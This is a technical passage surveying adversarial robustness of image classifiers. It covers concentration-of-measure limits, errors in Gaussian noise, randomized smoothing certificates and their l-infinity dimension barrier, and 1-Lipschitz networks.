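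They compared this limit with 60 networks, produced by training three architectures (the quadratic network, the network with two hidden layers and a much larger one with eight) on five amounts of data, with four random starts for each amount. The measured distances were all close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. The comparison does not cover the most accurate networks, because it includes only stages of training when a million random points were enough to estimate the error rate.

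The theorem does not rule out robust classifiers, since it places no constraint on a classifier that makes no errors. For this dataset, it implies that explaining why errors lie so close to data points comes down to explaining why the classifier makes any errors at all.

### From noise errors to adversarial distance

Noisy copies of a single photograph are spread almost evenly over a sphere centred on that photograph, though photographs in general are not spread this way. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of the photograph's d colour values almost always moves it an l2 distance close to σ√d. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect a classifier's errors on noisy images with its adversarial errors.

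Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at l2 distance r from the clean image, and that every point beyond it is an error. The errors then form a half-space. As with random directions, only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters. For Gaussian noise it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension, so the noise carries the image across the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives

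r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

which is positive when μ is below one half. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 2.33σ from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is √3,072 · σ, or about 55σ, away, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than the noisy copies are.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | The same, for σ = 0.1 | Noise length divided by this distance (d = 3,072) |
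|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 | 12 |

The distance grows slowly as the errors become rarer. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a flat boundary could withstand the usual l2 budget of 0.5 only if it misclassified no more than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Randomized smoothing, a method for certifying robustness, does a similar calculation in reverse.

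The theorem that holds without assuming a flat boundary is weaker. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all error sets that contain a share μ of the noisy copies, a half-space maximizes the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. That median is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for any classifier. The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. For example, a classifier could err only on points more than 57σ from the clean CIFAR-10 image. It would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies, and a typical noisy copy would be only 1.6σ from an error.

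Ford and colleagues tested whether real classifiers behave like the half-space. For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with training on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results lay close to the line r = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther from the clean image than the formula predicts.

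The formula is less exact for single images. In one CIFAR-10 example, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, it predicted a distance of 0.246 to the class "miniature poodle", and the attack reached that class at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

They also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image to test the theorem. For five networks, the median distance that PGD found, an upper bound on the true median, was close to the maximum that the inequality allows. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robustness mainly by reducing errors in noise, so the networks stayed near the same limit. Several published defences that had already failed against stronger attacks did not reduce errors in noise either, and the paper recommends testing in noise as an easy check on new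 defences.

The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues is a counterexample. It resists small l-infinity perturbations, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. The adversarially trained network appears to round each pixel to black or white, which produces a decision boundary that is far from flat.

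Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied the same geometry by comparing adversarial and random perturbations. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and searched for an adversarial perturbation of each image. When they found one, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations with l2 norms up to a chosen multiple of the adversarial perturbation's norm. With the limit set at five times that norm, random perturbations changed the prediction for only 2.6% of the vulnerable test images.

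At ten times the norm, however, the share rose to 40.6%, whereas a flat boundary at the distance the attack found would give only about 0.003%. The attack may have overestimated the distance, and a flat boundary about 1.6 times closer would account for the result. A boundary that bends towards the image could also explain it.

### Impossibility theorems and what they assume

Several papers from 2018 extend the argument from spheres to much larger families of data. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers any concentrated distribution, meaning one where nearly all of the data lies close to any set that holds half of it. If a classifier errs on some fixed share of inputs, such as 1%, then expanding the error set by a small distance covers half of the distribution, and a second small expansion covers almost all of it. When inputs consist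 of d independent entries, an attacker can cause an error on nearly every input by changing a number of entries proportional to √d. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the paper leaves open whether real images are concentrated.

Shafahi and colleagues work with the box of all possible images and assume that each class has a probability density that never exceeds some bound U, where U = 1 means that the class fills the whole box evenly. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the box. A random image from it is either misclassified or within l2 distance ε of a different prediction, with probability at least

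1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If U = 1, this probability is 99.97% at ε = 1, in any number of dimensions. The result is much weaker if the class is less spread out. If a class fills a smaller box with sides half as long, its density is 2^d, and for d = 3,072 the bound gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18.4, 37 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Real photographs probably occupy a far smaller share of the full box than this class does.

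The same expression holds for the l-infinity norm, but it is nearly useless there because an l-infinity perturbation above 1 would exceed the full range of a colour value. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the box expand as slowly under l-infinity as the expression allows, so the weakness does not come from their proof.

They also argue that dimension by itself is not the cause. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions and exactly doubles the l2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier. The image's l2 norm also doubles, so the problem is no harder. But ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which suggests that the training is responsible. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072, and found the CIFAR-10 classifier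 much more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which corresponds to a lower U.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function g turns a vector of independent normal variables into an image, as many image-generating networks do, instead of assuming a density on the box. If g has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then nearby vectors give nearby images, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality carries over from the vectors to the images. When no class holds more than half of the images, at least 80% of them are within 2L of an image with a different predicted class. If g is scaled to preserve average norms, a typical image has a norm of about √k, where k is the number of entries in the input vector. The perturbation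 is therefore small relative to the image if k is large and L is not.

This theorem covers any change of prediction, not only errors, so it also applies to perfect classifiers and to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations do not fool people, then the theorem's assumption is false, and no smooth function of a high-dimensional Gaussian vector can generate natural images.

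They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a trained image generator with k = 100. The limit implies that, for a quarter of the images, some perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's norm changes the prediction. The corresponding measured perturbation size was 0.02% of the norm for an ordinarily trained network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Both sizes are so far below the limit that it cannot explain the networks' vulnerability.

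### How concentrated real images are

Gilmer and colleagues asked the same question about real data, without using a generator. They looked for a hypothetical set of errors that would contain 1% of MNIST digits while staying as far as possible from the rest. They chose a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most, and the average l2 distance to it was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. For the network from Mądry and colleagues, with an error rate of 1.4%, it was an estimated 5.0. A network can therefore become much more robust at about the same error rate, which is not possible on the spheres.

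The difference comes from the shape of the data. A sphere extends equally in every direction, so all caps of a given size are equally close to the rest of it. MNIST digits vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. Errors along a direction of high variation can be far from most of the data, whereas errors along a direction of low variation are close to all of it.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. The method uses samples from a dataset to search for a region that holds a chosen share of the data and whose expansion by ε adds as little data as possible. Each region found gives a level of robust accuracy that concentration does not rule out, and a better region might raise that level. In most of the l2 and l-infinity settings they tried, the best trained networks fell far short of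 that level, so they concluded that concentration is not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimates concentration by searching among half-spaces, which are the optimal regions for Gaussian data under l2. For CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy that concentration is known to permit from about 82% to above 93%. The new figure is about twice the robust accuracy that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues achieved.

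These estimates show only that a suitable region exists. They ignore the labels, and no one has trained a network whose errors fall in such a region. Still, they are strong evidence against concentration as the main explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, similarly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, one that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

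Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data lie mostly in regions of very small volume. They also prove that this is sufficient if the regions for different classes are far enough apart. The paper calls data packed into a small volume "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. Photographs plausibly meet the small-volume condition, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static.

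### Why training can miss a robust classifier

Ordinary training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust, nearly perfect classifier for the concentric spheres from a modest number of training points. The construction works because two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so the distances between points can be used to tell which sphere they are on. The same task is very hard for standard networks in high dimensions.

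Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network at a perfect solution, with 500 correct coefficients, and further training moved it away from that solution. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. The training loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and moving some coefficients out of the correct range can increase that confidence.

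Preferring small weights can also favour a non-robust network. Suppose there are 100 training points, 50 in each class, all of length √d and perpendicular to one another. A network with one hidden layer can give each training point its own hidden unit, with a threshold that keeps the unit at zero unless the input extends more than halfway towards that point. The decision boundary is then √d/2 from each training point. The network can instead use one hidden unit per class, which responds to the sum of that class's training points. This also fits the data, but the boundary is only √d/10 from each point, because an attacker can move a little towards all 50 points of the other class at once. The sum of this second network's squared weights is at most a fourteenth of what the robust network needs.

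Gradient descent tends to find networks that fit the data with small weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, for nearly perpendicular data, this tendency leads networks with one hidden layer to solutions that small l2 perturbations can fool, even though robust networks of the same kind also fit the data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to clusters of points with nearly perpendicular centres. In that setting, the trained network also classifies new points well, so the same tendency produces both the accuracy and the vulnerability. Both proofs assume that training takes infinitely small steps. Photographs are not nearly perpendicular to one another, so the theorems do not establish that this mechanism operates in image classifiers, though it may.

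Adversarial examples can also exist before any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves this for convolutional networks with random weights and any fixed number of layers, however wide. Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks whose layers became narrower. The new proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality, here for the set of all rotations in d dimensions. Because the randomness is in the weights, the result does not need the assumption about how images are distributed that weakens the other impossibility theorems. However, it does not show which of these adversarial examples remain after training.

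## Randomized smoothing: certificates from Gaussian noise

A classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise gives the distance to its nearest error only if the decision boundary is flat, and nobody can check that a neural network's boundary is flat enough. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image. A flat boundary is the worst case for this vote, so no attack within the distance calculated for a flat boundary can succeed, whatever the shape of the network's real boundary.

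### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f, usually a neural network, into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f(x + η) is most likely to equal, where η adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value. In practice, we estimate g(x) by running f on many copies of x, each with fresh noise, and taking the class that f predicts most often.

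Moving the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the old and new clouds overlap heavily, f's predictions on one constrain its predictions on the other. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, but the overlap depends only on the noise's spread along δ, which is 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 therefore moves the cloud by one standard deviation.

The vote is useful only if f recognizes noisy images, so researchers usually train f on them. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified the correct class for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, even at radius zero, when the network was trained only on clean images. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%.

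### The worst case for a given vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius that the vote can guarantee. Earlier proofs by other groups gave smaller radii for the same vote. Suppose f predicts class A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and any other class on at most a share p_B. The guarantee depends on how far the vote for A could fall if an attacker moves the image by δ.

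To find out, imagine designing the worst possible f. We must assign class A to a region that holds a share p_A of the cloud around x, and we want that region to hold as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. The best points to include are those where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. This is the reasoning of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of the second density to the first at a point z is

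exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²) / (2σ²) )

The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier that predicts A up to some distance along δ and another class beyond it. For the A side to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards this boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the share for A falls to

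Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The same argument, applied to the rival class, shows that its share can rise to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Class A wins as long as the first share exceeds the second. They become equal when ‖δ‖₂ reaches the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16. As the perturbation grows, the guarantee on the vote weakens as follows:

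| l2 norm of the perturbation | Lowest possible share for A | Highest possible share for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| 1.0 | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| 1.16 | 50% | 50% |

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same expression as the half-space estimate for errors in noise. Here it is a lower bound on the distance from x to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary, whereas the half-space estimate applied to the base classifier and could be too large or too small. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

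For fixed vote shares, R is proportional to σ. But more noise makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers p_A, so σ controls a trade-off between accuracy and radius.

### Why the certified region is an l2 ball

The density of Gaussian noise depends only on the distance from the centre, so the two shares depend on δ only through its l2 norm. A change to one pixel and a change spread over the whole image get the same guarantee if they have the same l2 norm.

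Cohen and colleagues also proved a converse: for every δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x, but its smoothed version changes its prediction at x + δ. The linear classifier from the derivation is an example. The vote shares therefore certify exactly the perturbations in an l2 ball of radius R. This shape depends on the noise distribution. Laplace noise leads to guarantees in the l1 norm. Gaussian noise with a different standard deviation for each colour value gives an ellipsoid, which follows from rescaling the axes so that the standard deviations are equal.

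An l2 certificate also covers the largest l-infinity cube that fits inside the ball, which gives a certified l-infinity radius of R/√d. For R = 1.16, this is 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet radius is less than one step of 8-bit colour, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who changes every value by one step. A larger cube would not be certified, because its corners would lie outside the ball, where the vote shares give no guarantee.

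### Counting the votes

No formula gives p_A for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, using a method that gives too high a bound in at most 0.1% of runs.
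4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 4 treats all the remaining votes as belonging to a single rival. This is simple, but it leaves some inputs uncertified that could be certified. If the top class has a share of 40% and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.51σ, but the procedure abstains.

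The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance per image that an unlucky sample produces too large a radius. More copies bring the bound closer to the true share, p_A. If 99% of the copies agree and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.99 with 1,000 copies and 1.145 with 100,000, compared with 1.163 if p_A were known exactly.

Sampling also limits the radius even when every copy agrees. A class with a true share of 0.001^(1/n) has a 0.1% chance of winning all n votes, so the bound on the share cannot exceed this value. At n = 100,000 the value is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8.

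| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

This limit applies even to a base classifier that predicts the same class for every input, for which the true radius is infinite.

Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call at that sample size. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by choosing a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves two classes almost tied. The exact vote would still favour the original class, but a classifier that samples only a few copies would often abstain.

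### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noisy images and certified 500 test images. At an l2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 49%, with a sampling error of about two points. At the time, no other certification method had worked on full-resolution ImageNet. Smoothing greatly reduced clean accuracy, to 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) improved on this without training a network to classify noisy images. Its method denoises each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The two models together can serve as the base classifier because the theorem assumes nothing about f. The denoiser has 552 million parameters. The classifier has 305 million and is 88.6% accurate on clean images.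 Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%.

Both sets of results use the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all of them. A classifier with σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.95 with 100,000 copies, and one with σ = 1 loses much of its accuracy at small radii. The best σ also varies between images, but choosing it for each image is risky because the derivation assumes the same σ for the original and changed images, and an attacker who changes the image might also change the choice of σ.

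Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, even if it varies elsewhere. The proof uses the fact that moving an image by δ changes Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. To keep σ constant within the ball, they treat choosing σ as a classification problem and smooth that classifier too. One smoothed network picks σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which its choice cannot change. A second classifies the image using that σ and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each step is allowed a 0.05% chance of failure, for a total of 0.1%. With 10,000 noisy copies, certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

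The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. Sun and colleagues ran the diffusion method with σ = 0.5 throughout for comparison.

| l2 radius | Noise-trained network (2019), best σ | Diffusion denoising (2022), best σ | Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | Dual smoothing (2025), σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 82.8 | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 48.0 |
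| 1.5 | not given | 38.1 | 34.8 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 29.5 | 0 | 17.0 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 13.1 | 0 | not given |

Cohen and colleagues report 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 and list the noise level as σ = 0.5. They presumably meant σ = 1, because at σ = 0.5 the largest radius one can certify with 100,000 noisy copies of an input is 1.91.

The diffusion method's advantage over the 2019 networks almost disappears at radius 3.0. One likely reason is that it used only 10,000 copies per ImageNet image. With σ = 1 and the same confidence level, a certificate at radius 3.0 then allows at most 3 copies to disagree. With 100,000 copies, about 100 may disagree, which is more than three times as large a fraction.

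Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing improves ImageNet certified accuracy by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts σ to the image. These gains are relative; at radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 41.0% to 48.0%. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at all three radii. At radius 2.0 it certified nothing, while dual smoothing certified 17.0% of images and a fixed σ of 1 certified 24.0%. The case for adapting σ is stronger on CIFAR-10, where dual smoothing certified 6.7% of images at radius 2.0 and the best fixed σ certified 4.9%, although only dual smoothing had a classifier fine-tuned for the task.

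### A faster method and its guarantee

Lin and colleagues try to avoid running the network repeatedly. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image and uses its derivatives to approximate how noise would change the class scores. It converts this approximation into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes much less compute than running the network 100,000 times. The method then counts how often class A has the highest probability, uses the count to compute a confidence bound, and puts that bound into Cohen and colleagues' formula for the radius.

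Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds for one compact network. Lin and colleagues also report much higher certified accuracy. For a network trained without noise, they report 85.4% at radius zero and 75.2% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

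These accuracies are not certificates in Cohen and colleagues' sense, because the confidence bound accounts for random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour in noise. Lin and colleagues prove a bound only for the last step, which replaces a normal approximation of the class scores with the Dirichlet distribution, and they assume that those scores vary little. They do not bound the error of the normal approximation itself. That error is probably large, because the approximation is based on derivatives at the clean image, and at σ = 0.5 the noise is about 200 times as long as the median distance to the decision boundary that Rony and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

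The 8.4% that Lin and colleagues obtained by sampling noisy copies supports this objection, because it means that for most test images, sampling did not show that the correct class won a majority of the real votes. A method that certifies 85.4% of images for the same kind of network must therefore be wrong about the vote for most of them. The theorem also does not apply to the Dirichlet probabilities themselves, since they are not the average output of one fixed classifier over Gaussian noise.

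Lin and colleagues' comparison also includes UCAN, a 2025 method, with 50.1% on ImageNet at radius 1.0. UCAN uses asymmetric noise, whose natural certified region is not a ball, so how its radius compares with an l2 radius depends on how one measures the region.

### The dimension barrier for l-infinity certificates

Dividing by √d makes the certified l-infinity radius much smaller when d is large. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms, but for l-infinity, a short argument shows why changing the noise cannot remove the factor of √d.

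An l-infinity attacker with budget ε can move each of an image's d colour values up or down by ε, which gives 2^d possible perturbations of l2 norm ε√d. If the smoothing noise has an average variance of s² per colour value, whatever its distribution, then its variance along the directions of these perturbations also averages s². The noise therefore has a standard deviation of at most s along at least one of these directions. Once ε√d is several times s, a base classifier that uses only the image's component in that direction can separate the original noisy images from the shifted ones, so the perturbation changes the majority vote.

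The vote shares therefore cannot certify an l-infinity radius above some constant times s/√d, and changing the noise distribution can improve only the constant. For p_A = 0.99, Chebyshev-type inequalities bound the constant by about 11, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.33. If the noise values are independent and identically distributed, their combined effect along the attack direction is close to normal in high dimensions, so the limit is close to the Gaussian value.

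In 2020, Greg Yang and coauthors, Avrim Blum and coauthors, and Aounon Kumar and coauthors each published limits of this kind. Blum's group titled its paper *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Certifying the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 with p_A = 0.99 would need Gaussian noise with σ = 2.6, more than twice the full range of a colour value. The clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had dropped to 44% at σ = 1.

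The barrier applies to certificates that use only the vote shares, so a method that uses more information about the base classifier might certify a larger radius. A higher dimension is also not always harmful, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar. Averaging a 224 by 224 image over 4 by 4 blocks gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so Cohen and colleagues argue that a higher-resolution version of the same image can tolerate proportionally more noise. If σ grows with the side length of the image, then R and √d grow at the same rate, and the l-infinity radius stays the same. The certificate is limited by how much noise the classification task can tolerate at a given resolution.

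The translated certificates were still competitive at small budgets. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Yang's group with showing that l2 certificates from Gaussian smoothing, converted by the inequality between norms, could give state-of-the-art certified l-infinity robustness. This is consistent with the barrier, because a small l-infinity budget on small images requires only a modest l2 radius. The table converts four l-infinity budgets to l2 radii and gives the certified accuracy that published l2 results imply for each. Each accuracy was reported at a radius at least as large as the one needed.

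| Dataset | l-infinity budget | l2 radius needed | Implied certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 | at least 57.0% (diffusion denoising) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | at least 8.8% (dual smoothing) |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 1.52 | at least 29.5% (diffusion denoising) |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | none at σ = 1, even with 100,000 copies |

On CIFAR-10, the implied accuracy falls from 57.0% to 8.8% as the budget grows from 2/255 to the standard 8/255. At 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under attack, but that accuracy is not guaranteed.

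### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate obtained by voting applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover a deployed system that runs the base network alone.

A certificate also does not establish that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can receive a large radius, which guarantees only that it stays wrong for every image within that radius. Certified accuracy can exclude these cases because test images have labels. Images in deployment have no labels, but a certificate can still show that an attacker did not change the prediction. Suppose the classifier receives an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε, and certifies a radius larger than ε around it. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same class, whether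 or not that class is correct.

Whether the certified radius matters depends on what the attacker can do. Turning a 5 by 5 pixel square from black to white has an l2 norm of 8.7, more than twice the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 1. So the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can put a small sticker in the scene.

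## Lipschitz networks: certificates built into the architecture

A Lipschitz network can certify an image in a single forward pass, without the random sampling that randomized smoothing needs. Its architecture limits how fast the class scores can change as the image changes, whereas smoothing imposes a similar limit by averaging over noise.

### From a score gap to a safe radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x, and suppose that F has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most L. A perturbation δ then changes the scores by a vector u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. Let A be the class with the highest score and B any rival. The gap between their scores changes by u_A − u_B, which is the dot product of u with a vector that has 1 in position A, −1 in position B and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The prediction cannot change until the gap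 closes, and the runner-up has the smallest gap, so the certified radius is

R = (F_A(x) − F_B(x)) / (√2 · L)

where B is now the runner-up. If the top two scores are 1.2 and 0.7 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/√2 = 0.354, or about 90/255. In the worst case, the perturbation lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up's by 0.25. Researchers commonly test these networks at a budget of 36/255, or 0.141, for which a gap of 0.2 is enough.

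The gap is a poor measure of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, which closed within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certified a radius of 0.24 with a gap of only 0.34.

Training must still widen the gaps, or the certificates will be valid but tiny. A common loss is the amount by which the correct class's lead falls short of √2 · L · ε, which reaches zero once the network certifies the image at budget ε.

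### Why the l2 norm suits the construction

If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. For a linear layer Wx + b, the l2 constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The usual activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), have a constant of 1.

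The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product gives a bound of 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In ordinary deep networks this looseness builds up across layers, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting numerical bounds vacuous.

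Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, avoid the problem. All their singular values equal 1, so they preserve the l2 length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. A network with orthogonal weights and suitable activations is therefore 1-Lipschitz (L is at most 1) at any depth, and its linear layers do not shrink the score gaps.

Under the l-infinity norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute row sum of W, and the certified radius is the score gap divided by 2L. The row sum is easier to compute than a singular value, but l-infinity has no good substitute for orthogonal matrices. A square matrix that preserves the l-infinity norm of every vector can only reorder entries and flip signs, so it cannot combine information from different pixels. A 45-degree rotation has absolute row sums of 1.41, so we would have to divide it by 1.41 to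 make it 1-Lipschitz. A 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix with entries of ±1/32 has absolute row sums of 32. Dividing by 32 at every layer would soon leave almost no gap between the scores.

Special architectures for l-infinity replace the ordinary weighted sum. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and coauthors introduced l-infinity-distance networks, in which each unit outputs the l-infinity distance between its input and a learned vector. By the triangle inequality, that output cannot change by more than the input does. SortNet, a later design, sorts each unit's inputs by size and takes a weighted sum, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1.

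An activation called GroupSort also uses sorting, which it applies within small groups of values. Cem Anil and coauthors proved in 2019 that 1-Lipschitz GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof is for l-infinity geometry and does not immediately carry over to l2, the norm used for most of these networks' certificates.

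### Three ways to impose the constraint

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and coauthors introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero only when WᵀW = I. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. For a layer with singular values 1 and 0.5, the 1 stays fixed and the 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. During real training, the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away, so the layers end up only close to orthogonal. If each of 32 layers has a largest singular value of 1.01, the bound on L is 1.37, and a certificate computed with L = 1 overstates the provable radius by 37%.

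Parameterization makes the constraint exact by training an unrestricted matrix θ and computing W from it. The Cayley transform, for example, sets A = θ − θᵀ and

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

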